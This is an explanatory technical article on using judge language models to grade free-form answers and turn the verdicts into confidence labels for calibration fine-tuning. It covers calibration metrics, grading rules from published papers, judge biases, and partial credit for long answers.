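# Using a judge model to grade open-ended answers and produce confidence labels

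## What a confidence label is and why a judge model is used to make one

A language model can state how likely its own answer is to be right, for instance by adding "80% confident" at the end. This is called verbalized confidence. Models tend to do this badly without special training, and *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes current models as often reporting very high confidence in false answers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can help, but each example needs a target number for the model to learn from, called the confidence label. When the questions have free-form answers, the label usually comes from a second language model, the judge, which reads the question, the model's answer and a reference answer that counts as correct, and returns a verdict such as correct or incorrect.

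A confidence label is the number a model is trained to state as its confidence in an answer. Suppose a model is asked "Which city was the first capital of the United States under the Constitution?" and answers "NYC" with 70% confidence. The reference answer is "New York City", so the model is right and the label could be 100%. But if the same model names New York in only six tries out of ten and Philadelphia in the other four, 60% seems better. A program that compares the two strings letter by letter would mark "NYC" wrong and produce a label of 0%. Anyone who builds labels therefore has to decide what quantity the label measures and how to find out whether an answer is right.

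### Calibration and its metrics

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, give the formal condition, which amounts to

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

for every $p$ from 0 to 1. Of all the answers to which the model attaches 70%, 70% should be right. The condition concerns groups of answers, so nobody can tell from the "NYC" answer alone whether 70% was a calibrated thing to say. A model that states 90% and is right 70% of the time is overconfident. One that states 50% and is right 70% of the time is underconfident.

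Three metrics recur in this field, and ten answers are enough to show how they work:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

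Here the ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Because ECE uses absolute values, a model with an ECE of 0.15 could be overconfident or underconfident. ECE values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers bin predictions differently. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) uses bins of equal width, whereas *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts equal numbers of predictions into ten bins.

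**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01, and a wrong one gets 0.81. At 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The penalties for the ten answers add up to 2.25, for an average score of 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that always assigns 50% confidence scores 0.25.

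**AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\ \sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Chance level is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every stated confidence would leave it unchanged but make the calibration much worse.

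No single metric is enough. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. Similarly, a model that reported 60% confidence for each of the ten answers above would have an ECE of zero, because six of them are right. But its AUROC would fall to 0.5, meaning its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust, and its Brier score would worsen to 0.24.

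### Three quantities a label can measure

The simplest label is a single verdict on one particular answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. "NYC" gets 1, and "Philadelphia" would have gotten 0.

A sampled share takes more work because the labeller must draw many answers to the same question, get a verdict on each, and use the fraction that are right. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question and trained the model to predict whether it would answer correctly, using an extra numerical output rather than words. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training set held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which together approximate a label of 0.67. The share describes the question rather than any one answer, so a labeller who attached 0.6 to every answer in the capital-city example would also give "Philadelphia" 0.6. The share is also noisy: with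 a true success rate of 60%, its standard error is about 0.15 with ten samples and about 0.09 with thirty. Li and colleagues object to the noise of sampling-based labels in general and to the resources they require. Some of those labels measure how far the samples agree with one another, which differs from how often they are right because a model can repeat the same wrong answer thirty times.

Graded credit is for answers that are partly right. A model asked for three European cities may name only two, or may name three and add one in Africa. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) argues that a right-or-wrong label is too coarse for such cases and sorts answers into eight ordered classes. It labels the two-city answer "partial" and ranks it above the answer with the false addition. An ordering does not determine the number each class should receive, and researchers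 choose different values. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. When the retrieved evidence is inconclusive, the grader in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives 0.6, before a small adjustment, to an answer with some of the requested items.

Graded credit changes what the model's confidence means. A label of 0.5 on a half-right answer is a statement about quality, and the judge may be completely sure of it. A model that learns from such labels ends up stating the credit it expects to receive, so "50%" can describe an answer that is certainly half right or one that is right or wrong on a coin toss. A user can't tell these apart from the number. AUROC also needs a right-or-wrong outcome, so anyone reporting it with graded labels must first pick a cut-off. (Long answers make partial credit unavoidable, and a later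 section deals with scoring them claim by claim.)

### Why right-or-wrong verdicts can teach probabilities

It seems odd that a model could learn to say "67%" from labels that are only ever 0 or 1. It works because the model meets many questions that it has no means of telling apart, and it has to give all of them the same confidence. Suppose it is right on a share $\eta$ of them. If it states $p$ each time, its expected Brier loss is

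$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = (p-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The second term does not depend on $p$, so the average loss is lowest at $p = \eta$. With $\eta$ at two thirds, the average loss is 0.333 for stating 100%, 0.277 for stating 90%, and 0.222 for stating 67%. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule, and the logarithmic loss is another example. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that once the answer exists, it is either right or wrong, and the uncertainty belongs to a predictor with limited information or computing power.

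The choice of loss matters here more than one might expect. Suppose a developer writes "100%" after every right answer and "0%" after every wrong one, then trains the model to imitate that text in the ordinary way. On the questions above, the model learns to produce "100%" with probability two thirds. Ask for its most likely output and it says "100%", which is exactly the overconfidence that training was meant to remove. Li and colleagues avoid this by applying the Brier score to the confidence tokens themselves. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model outputs $i$ percent, their loss is

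$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

They prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, their method cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ECE from 0.48 to 0.04, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's only from 0.63 to 0.42.

In the mathematics, $\eta$ is the share of answers labeled 1, whether or not those labels are correct. If the grader is wrong, the model learns to predict the grader's labels rather than the truth.

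### Where string matching breaks down

Early confidence fine-tuning largely avoided this problem by using tasks with checkable answers. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on arithmetic, where a program generates the correct answer, and used the model's accuracy on each type of problem as the label. Kadavath and colleagues graded trivia answers by string comparison and showed the model ten worked examples first, so that its answers were almost always in the expected format.

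Free-form answers are hard to grade by exact matching because a correct answer can be worded in several ways. Exact matching rejects "NYC" for "New York City". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", for which "the FBI" and "F.B.I." are equally good. Counting shared words instead of matching whole strings does not solve this. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian et al., 2022) shows that when the question is whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, "Napoleon" gets a word-overlap score of zero against the reference "Napoleon's".

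Loosening the check to accept any reply that contains the reference answer lets through replies that should fail. If the reference is "New York City", the reply "New York City, Philadelphia or possibly Boston" passes because one of its three candidates matches, while "NYC" still fails. Kapoor and colleagues give both problems as reasons for using a language model as the grader.

Adlakha and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* that exact matching rejected 78% of the answers people had approved and accepted only 1 of the 239 they had rejected. More recently, Feng and colleagues found that exact matching wrongly rejected a smaller share, 48 of 115 right answers, and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Accepting any reply that contained the reference answer reduced the wrongly rejected answers to 19 but let in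 2 wrong ones.

Errors this one-sided can make confidence estimates worse. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence and picked the best according to exact-match labels. The chosen adjustments beat the unadjusted confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored with those labels, but were 0.103 points worse when scored with human labels on the same 141 answers, because they had lowered confidence in correct answers. On a new set of questions, the adjustments were worse by only 0.017 points, which is within the range of chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

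A judge model removes most of these errors. Kapoor and colleagues compared accuracy estimates with human grading on five subjects. The "contains the reference" rule was off by 16.8 percentage points on average, GPT-3.5 Turbo by 8.7 and GPT-4 by 4.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than the string rule in anatomy and mathematics, so replacing a string rule with a judge may not improve accuracy, although both of those judges are now old. The choice hardly matters for closed questions. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, a judge and a string matcher agreed on 97.9% of closed questions. An annotator checked 150 of the disagreements and sided with the judge in 91.3% of them.

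Users ask open-ended questions, so confidence labels made from multiple-choice answers would describe a different task, even though those answers are trivial to grade. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a language model given a reference answer measures free-form ability more accurately than either multiple choice or a judge without a reference.

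According to Yotkova and colleagues, the drawbacks of judges include expense, sensitivity to prompt wording, poor reproducibility and known biases. A judge also can't easily make up for a bad reference answer. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo and colleagues (2023) traced 14% of exact-match failures to ambiguous questions or incorrect reference answers. On those failures, the automated graders they tested did barely better than exact matching.

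### The pipeline, and where judge errors enter

The whole procedure has five steps.

1. **Sample answers.** Run the model on questions that have reference answers. One answer per question is enough for single verdicts, while a sampled share needs many.
2. **Grade them.** Give the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and record the verdict. The next section covers the prompt.
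3. **Convert verdicts into labels.** Use 1 and 0, an average over samples, or graded credit. Refusals to answer need a rule too: in the fresh test by Feng and colleagues, the loss under human labels was clearly distinguishable from zero only when the 32 abstentions counted as failures.
4. **Fine-tune.** Train the model so that its stated confidence moves towards the label. Kapoor and colleagues found that a thousand graded examples were enough to beat the untrained methods they compared.
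5. **Check.** Compute ECE, Brier score and AUROC on questions that played no part in training.

The judge can make errors at step 2, and steps 3 and 4 don't correct them. If the judge rejects "NYC", the label is 0 and training lowers the model's confidence in a correct answer. If the judge accepts the reply with three cities, training raises the model's confidence in a guess.

Grading mistakes can enter again at step 5, because the test answers need grading too. In the ten-answer example, a judge that wrongly rejected one right answer given at 90% confidence would raise the measured ECE from 0.15 to 0.25, though the model had not changed. Using the same judge for training and testing is riskier still, because a model that has learned the judge's mistakes will look well calibrated when that judge grades the test. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty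 Expression in LLMs* (2026) used a Qwen model as the judge during training and a Gemini model for evaluation. This guards against mistakes that only one judge makes, but not against mistakes that both make.

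## Grading short answers against a reference

A short answer names one thing, such as a person, a date or a number, so the judge can compare it with the reference in a single step. Most are clearly right or wrong. The rest need rules, and researchers have chosen different ones, so the same answer can get a label of 1 under one prompt and 0 under another.

### What the judge sees

The judge needs the question as well as the reference answer and the model's answer, because whether the two answers are equivalent depends on the question. Kapoor and colleagues imagine a question about what people call moving quickly on foot, for which the reference is "run" and the model's answer is "A bank run". Both answers contain the word "run", and the judge can tell only from the question that they mean different things.

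It helps to give the judge as little else as possible. The judge in *Cortex* (2026) receives only the final answer, extracted from the model's reply. For confidence labels, the most important thing to leave out is the confidence statement. The 95% in "Philadelphia, 95% confident" may sway the judge's verdict, and the label would then partly reflect how sure the model sounded. Judges can also mark hedged answers down, which a later section explains. Tian and colleagues separated the answer from the confidence, in some experiments by requesting the probability in a second turn, and in others by requesting both at once but on separate lines, which a program can easily split.

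Doubt expressed in words is harder to remove from an answer than a numeric confidence score. "I think it's Philadelphia, but I'm not sure" has to be reduced to "Philadelphia" before grading, and a careless program might remove too much. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) leaves the answer's wording unchanged and uses a grading prompt that instructs the judge to ignore explanations and linguistic cues. This is simpler, but it only works if the judge follows the instruction. A labeller can check by grading a sample of answers with and without the hedges and counting how many verdicts change.

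### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Many graders use the three verdicts defined in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). That paper introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. For example, the reference answer to the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup is Wout Weghorst.

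- **Correct:** the answer fully contains the reference and does not contradict it. Naming Weghorst and adding the minutes of his goals is correct.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and so is naming Weghorst and adding that van Dijk may have scored too.
- **Not attempted:** the answer does not fully give the reference but contains nothing that contradicts it. "I don't know" belongs here, as does advice to look the match up online.

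Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with the judge on two. They did not study the judge formally, and their questions are, by design, unusually easy to grade.

The third verdict, "not attempted", matters for confidence labels because a refusal makes no claim that could be right or wrong. When each label comes from a single verdict, the simplest policy is to leave refusals out of training. But guesses should stay in, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* counts even random guesses as attempts. Guesses should carry low confidence, so a judge that marks them "not attempted" removes the most needed examples from training.

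Sometimes the judge fails to return a usable verdict. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which reuses the SimpleQA prompt with GPT-5-mini as the judge, counts these failures as not attempted. That is safer than counting them as incorrect, which would give some right answers a label of 0.

### Rules for awkward answers

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote separate grading prompts for questions with one right answer, questions with several, and questions too ambiguous to answer. Their single-answer prompt differs from the others in a few places:

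| Answer | Wei and colleagues | *Cortex* | Goloburda and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Not attempted | Not attempted | Refused | Wrong |
| Incomplete, nothing false | Not attempted | Incorrect, or not attempted if very vague | Incorrect | Wrong |
| Right, with harmless detail | Correct | Correct | Correct | No explicit rule |
| Right answer plus a rival | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Wrong |

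Incomplete answers cause the most disagreement. Suppose the question asks for a day, month and year, and the model gives only the year. Under the SimpleQA definitions, this counts as "not attempted". But Wei and colleagues' own judge marked a human trainer's answer "incorrect" when it gave only the year and the question also asked for the month. For a confidence label, "incorrect" seems better, because the model attempted an answer and the user did not get what they asked for.

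Whether the judge should check **extra details** depends on what the model's confidence covers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about who governed Assam from February to May 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa, then added that he served until May 1950. If the added date is wrong, the rule in *Cortex* rejects the whole answer because it adds a false claim, while Goloburda and colleagues' rule accepts it because the name is still correct. Ignoring the date makes sense if the confidence applies only to the name, but the judge should check the date too if users will take "90% confident" to cover the whole sentence.

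A response that gives **several competing answers** counts as wrong under all four prompts. Otherwise a model could list every plausible candidate and earn a label of 1. The grading prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* has a separate category for responses that offer two or more candidates without choosing one. Under that prompt, a response that first expresses doubt and then names a candidate counts as choosing it.

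For questions with several valid answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", Goloburda and colleagues instead accept an answer only if every item in it appears in the reference set, even if it leaves some out. For ambiguous questions such as "When was that building constructed?", they count a request for clarification as correct. A reply that also gives a date counts as an answer, so it is wrong. A human annotator graded 50 answers from each model for each type of question and agreed with the GPT-5 judge on 98.0% of the single-answer questions, 99.3% of the multi-answer ones and all of the ambiguous ones.

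**Numbers** need an explicit tolerance. The original SimpleQA rule required an answer to match the reference to the reference's last significant figure, so for a reference of 120k, "115k" and "124k" pass and "113k" fails. The rule is ambiguous for round numbers. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the reference is 200. A model's answer of 180 passes if 200 has one significant figure but fails if it has three. Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with a range written into each numeric reference. For the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738, they accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. After this change, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

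Haas and colleagues found these cases by having the judge grade each answer ten times with a setting that makes its output more random, then reading the answers whose verdicts varied most. This takes little effort and helps find gaps in a prompt before grading thousands of answers. It won't reveal cases where the judge makes the same mistake every time, or where the reference is wrong.

### A worked case: Kapoor and colleagues

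Kapoor and colleagues document the whole procedure from grading to training, which makes their 2024 paper a good case to follow even though its judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is long out of date. They store each training example as a tuple

$$(Q,\ A,\ \hat{A},\ C)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $A$ the reference answer, $\hat{A}$ the model's answer and $C$ the verdict.

Their grading prompt gives the problem and the correct answer, then presents the model's answer as a student's. The answer must be correct and specific but not "overcomplete", and giving two different answers counts as wrong. The judge should not penalize small formatting differences, such as "NYC" for "New York City". It outputs only yes or no, which takes little compute but leaves no explanation to inspect when a verdict looks odd.

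A year earlier, Tian and colleagues had used an even shorter prompt, with no rule for refusals or competing answers. They asked the judge only whether two answers to a question were semantically equivalent. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge on two datasets but switched to GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human evaluator.

Kapoor and colleagues' comparison with human grading, mentioned in the previous section, used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with the answer options removed. Llama-2-13B-chat answered them, and some of the researchers graded the answers by hand. The gaps between each method's accuracy estimate and the human one, in percentage points, varied a lot by subject:

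| Grading method | World religions | Philosophy | Anatomy | Chemistry | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substring match | 21.6 | 22.8 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 12.4 | **16.8** |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.4 | 2.3 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 14.8 | **8.7** |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 | **4.5** |

GPT-4 was within four points of the human figure in every subject except philosophy, where it was much further from it than GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A good average can therefore hide a single subject that accounts for most of the error.

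These are also differences between totals, which can hide a lot of mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepts $F_A$ answers and wrongly rejects $F_R$ out of $N$, then

$$\text{gap in accuracy} = \frac{|F_A - F_R|}{N}, \qquad \text{share of wrong verdicts} = \frac{F_A + F_R}{N}$$

A judge that wrongly accepts 10 answers out of 100 and wrongly rejects another 10 has a gap of zero, but 20 of its labels are wrong. The gap is only a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. GPT-4, with its one-point gap in chemistry, could have misgraded 1% of the answers or 20%. This uncertainty may be acceptable for ranking models, but not for making confidence labels, because training uses each verdict separately.

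A judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can nearly cancel out in its overall acceptance rate, even when there are many of both. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) reports a test in which a judge graded 200 answers to questions about videos. The judge accepted 55.5% of the answers, and people accepted 56.5%. But the judge accepted 40 answers that people rejected and rejected 42 that people accepted, so 41% of its verdicts were wrong.

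### Choosing examples for the judge's prompt

Many grading prompts include a few worked examples, each with a question, a reference, an answer and the right verdict. The balance of verdicts among these examples can affect how the judge grades other answers, so including only clear cases of good answers can skew its grading.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on two video question datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with a written reference, without access to the videos. They tried four sets of four examples. Two sets had two acceptances and two rejections, one had three acceptances and one rejection, and one had the reverse.

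With mostly accepting examples, measured accuracy was 26.8 points higher on NExT-QA than the average for the other three sets, and 15.6 points higher on MSVD-QA. The answering model had seen the same examples, so in principle its answers could have improved. But on the 200 answers per dataset that people also graded, the text of the answers was identical under every set of examples, and the judge's acceptance rate still jumped:

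| NExT-QA, 200 answers | Judge accepted | People accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 acceptance, 3 rejections | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 and 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 and 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 acceptances, 1 rejection | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |

People rejected 87 of these answers, so the judge that saw mostly examples of accepted answers would have given a label of 1 to about three quarters of the wrong answers. Showing the judge mostly examples of rejected answers did not lower its measured accuracy.

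Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so accepting examples strengthen that tendency while rejecting ones only cancel it. They did not measure this directly, and it fits their data imperfectly, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four comparisons. The evidence for the asymmetry is also thin. They tested only one set of examples with each skew, the accepting set had a different mix of question types, and they did not test a more extreme skew towards rejection or a larger judge. Still, there is little reason not to balance the examples, since doing so takes no real effort.

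Balance does not make the judge accurate, as the middle rows show. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all the tests, kappa between the judge and people stayed between 0.17 and 0.36, while the two human annotators reached about 0.69 with each other. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend trying at least four sets of examples and reporting the average and the spread. When they used one example instead of four, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% depending on the example drawn, though some of that spread may come from the answering model.

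### From verdicts to training text

The simplest way to produce a confidence label is to use one verdict per answer. Kapoor and colleagues show the model a question and its own answer, then ask whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The verdict determines which option the model learns to choose. The model's confidence is then the probability it assigns to "ii", so it doesn't have to write a percentage. They trained on about 20,000 examples, but adding more helped less after about 5,000.

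Each verdict has to stay paired with the answer it grades. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by keeping the verdicts but replacing the model's answers with wrong ones. A model trained on these altered pairs could still learn which questions were hard, and it did surprisingly well, but much worse than one trained on the real pairs.

If the model has to write its confidence as text, single verdicts are riskier because ordinary imitation training can teach it to write "100%" whenever it is more often right than wrong. Averaging over many answers avoids this. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, go one step further and correct the averages before turning them into words:

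1. **Sample.** They draw 100 answers per question in their main experiments and group those that mean the same thing. An answer's frequency is the share of samples in its group.
2. **Calibrate.** They check which answers are right and fit a curve from frequency to accuracy. The method, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. If answers with a frequency of 90% are right only 70% of the time, the curve turns 0.9 into 0.7.
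3. **Put into words.** They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bins, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
4. **Write the training text.** They append the phrase to the answer, as in "(with very high confidence)", and fine-tune the model on the result.

The second step made a large difference in one test on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. Llama-3.2-3B reached an AUROC of 0.784 with the curve and 0.680 without it. Prompting the model for its confidence gave 0.545.

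Hager and colleagues chose tasks with short, checkable answers, many of them multiple choice, so they could grade by comparing strings, after removing punctuation and standardizing capital letters, instead of using a judge model. They suggest using a language model to check answers on harder tasks but leave that to future work. Their results therefore show that the conversion can work with nearly clean verdicts, but provide little evidence about noisy ones. With free-form answers, a judge could make mistakes both in grouping answers and in grading them. If it fails to group "NYC" with "New York City", both get too low a frequency. If it accepts too many wrong answers, it raises the curve, which also raises the labels for questions it graded perfectly.

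*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar correction but expresses confidence as a number. The training sentence gives the model's most common answer and a confidence score. The score is the model's accuracy across all questions on which it was equally consistent, plus a random shift of up to 0.05 either way.

The training text has to include wrong answers, or it will contain no examples of low confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a plan to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, which removed the low-confidence examples. After a fix, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.774, but it was always either 5% or 95%, and the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

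The drawback is that training a model to write wrong answers may make it give more of them. When Hager and colleagues allowed up to three wrong answers per question instead of none, a small model's AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757, but its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 44.7%. They settled on at most one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a neater solution, which is to train the confidence tokens on every response but the reasoning and answer tokens only on correct ones. The model can then learn to assign low confidence to a wrong answer without learning to produce it.

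### One question from verdicts to training text

Suppose a model gives ten answers to "Which city was the first capital of the United States under the Constitution?", with "New York City" as the reference. After cutting any stated confidence, the judge returns these verdicts:

| Answer | Times | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | 3 | Correct |
| NYC | 2 | Correct |
| New York, where Washington took the oath in 1789 | 1 | Correct |
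| Philadelphia | 2 | Incorrect |
| New York or Philadelphia | 1 | Incorrect |
| I don't know | 1 | Not attempted |

With single verdicts, there are nine training examples, because the refusal is excluded. Six are labeled 1 and three are labeled 0. Two of the examples are "New York City. Confidence: 100%" and "Philadelphia. Confidence: 0%". The developer should train on all nine with a loss such as the Brier score rather than by plain imitation.

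With **the mean over samples**, the label is 6/10, or 60%, if the refusal counts as a failure, and 6/9, or 67%, if it is excluded. That difference is smaller than the sampling error on one question, but it goes in the same direction on every question where the model sometimes refuses, so it won't average out over the dataset. If refusals are excluded, the training text becomes "New York City. Confidence: 67%". The 67% is the model's success rate on the question, so it should not be attached to "Philadelphia" as well.

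With **a calibrated bin**, the New York answers form a group with a frequency of 0.6, and Philadelphia has a frequency of 0.2. Suppose, across all calibration questions, answers with a frequency of 0.6 were right 72% of the time and those with 0.2 were right 15% of the time. The two training texts are then "New York City (with high confidence)" and "Philadelphia (with very low confidence)".

If the model had instead said "Philadelphia" eight times out of ten, the last method might have labelled that wrong answer "high confidence". That label would still be calibrated if answers the model repeats that often are usually right and the model has no way to distinguish this one from the others.

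## Giving partial credit to long answers

A paragraph about Marie Curie might contain ten separately checkable claims, seven of them correct. A judge can give the whole paragraph one score, score each sentence, or check each claim against evidence such as a Wikipedia page. These methods produce different labels for the same text, so the meaning of "70% confident" depends on which one the developer used for training.

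### What "70% confident" can mean

Suppose the paragraph has four sentences. The first three contain two claims each, all correct. The fourth contains four claims, only one of which is correct.

| What the judge scores | Label | Meaning of "70% confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, all or nothing | 0 | There is a 70% chance that every claim is right |
| Whole answer, on a rubric | 0.80 | The expected rubric score is 0.70 |
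| Each sentence | 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 | The expected score of this sentence is 0.70 |
| Each claim | 1 for seven claims, 0 for three | There is a 70% chance that this claim is right |
| Each claim, then averaged | 0.70 | The expected share of right claims is 70% |

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. In the table's rubric, accuracy has half the weight, and the paragraph scores 0.7 on it. Completeness and clarity together have the other half, and the paragraph scores 0.9 there. The sentence scores average 0.81, well above the share of correct claims, because all three errors are in the same sentence.

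The expected share of right claims and the chance that every claim is right can be far apart. If claim $i$ of $n$ has probability $p_i$ of being right, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{share right}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \Pr(\text{all right}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ \text{ if the claims are independent}$$

If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the expected share of correct claims is 90%, however the claims are related. The chance that all ten are right depends on how they are related. It is only 35% if the claims are independent, but 90% if the only real doubt is whether the model has mixed Curie up with someone else, because then the claims are either all right or all wrong.

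An expected rubric score is a forecast of a grade. With the weights above, a clear and complete-looking answer with no true claims could get a label close to 0.5. (Judges also give credit for style when the rubric doesn't ask for it, which a later section covers.)

All-or-nothing labels magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts each true claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It then accepts all ten claims in a flawless answer with probability

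$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so about 40% of flawless answers get a label of 0. With twenty claims, about 64% do. To accept 95% of flawless ten-claim answers, the judge would have to accept 99.5% of true claims. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because one missing Wikipedia page can make the judge reject several claims at once. Depending on how the errors cluster, the figure for ten claims could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. With a label for each claim, the same judge mislabels 5% of the true claims regardless.

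All-or-nothing labels make the most sense in mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the result wrong. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had no labels for the individual steps of a solution, so they trained the model's confidence in each step using only whether the final answer was right. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong content improved when the model could flag uncertain steps. On a log scale, their 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.183 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.019. The same labels would be much less informative for a biography, because a correct birthplace would get a label of 0 whenever any other claim was wrong.

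### Confidence as a distribution over scores

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to separate partial credit from doubt, which a single graded label mixes together. They treat both correctness and confidence as distributions over score levels, so a model can be x% confident that its answer is y% correct. If scores from 0 to 5 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an answer that is certainly 60% right has all its probability on 0.6, while an answer with a 60% chance of being completely right and a 40% chance of being worthless has 60% on 1 and 40% on 0.

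Huang and colleagues also treat correctness as a distribution because evaluators can disagree about a long answer. GPT-4 scored correctness on three of the four datasets. On one of them, ASQA, its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human scores, compared with 0.48 for the dataset's own metric. The researchers estimated the answering model's confidence either by having it grade its own answer many times without the reference or by measuring how similar the answer was to its other answers to the same question.

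Their error measure, ECE-M, applies ordinary ECE to each score level $s$, as if the model had made a separate prediction that the answer would score exactly $s$. It then weights the results by how often each level occurs:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} \Pr(Y = s)\;\text{ECE}(s)$$

ECE-M ignores the distance between levels, so when the true score is 1, it treats confidence placed on 0.8 as no better than confidence placed on 0. As a result, a useless method can get a reasonably good ECE-M. One baseline usually put all its confidence on the lowest score, and its correlation with the true scores was close to zero, yet its ECE-M on ASQA was 28.2%, slightly better than the 29.0% for repeated self-grading. Huang and colleagues therefore report correlation alongside ECE-M.

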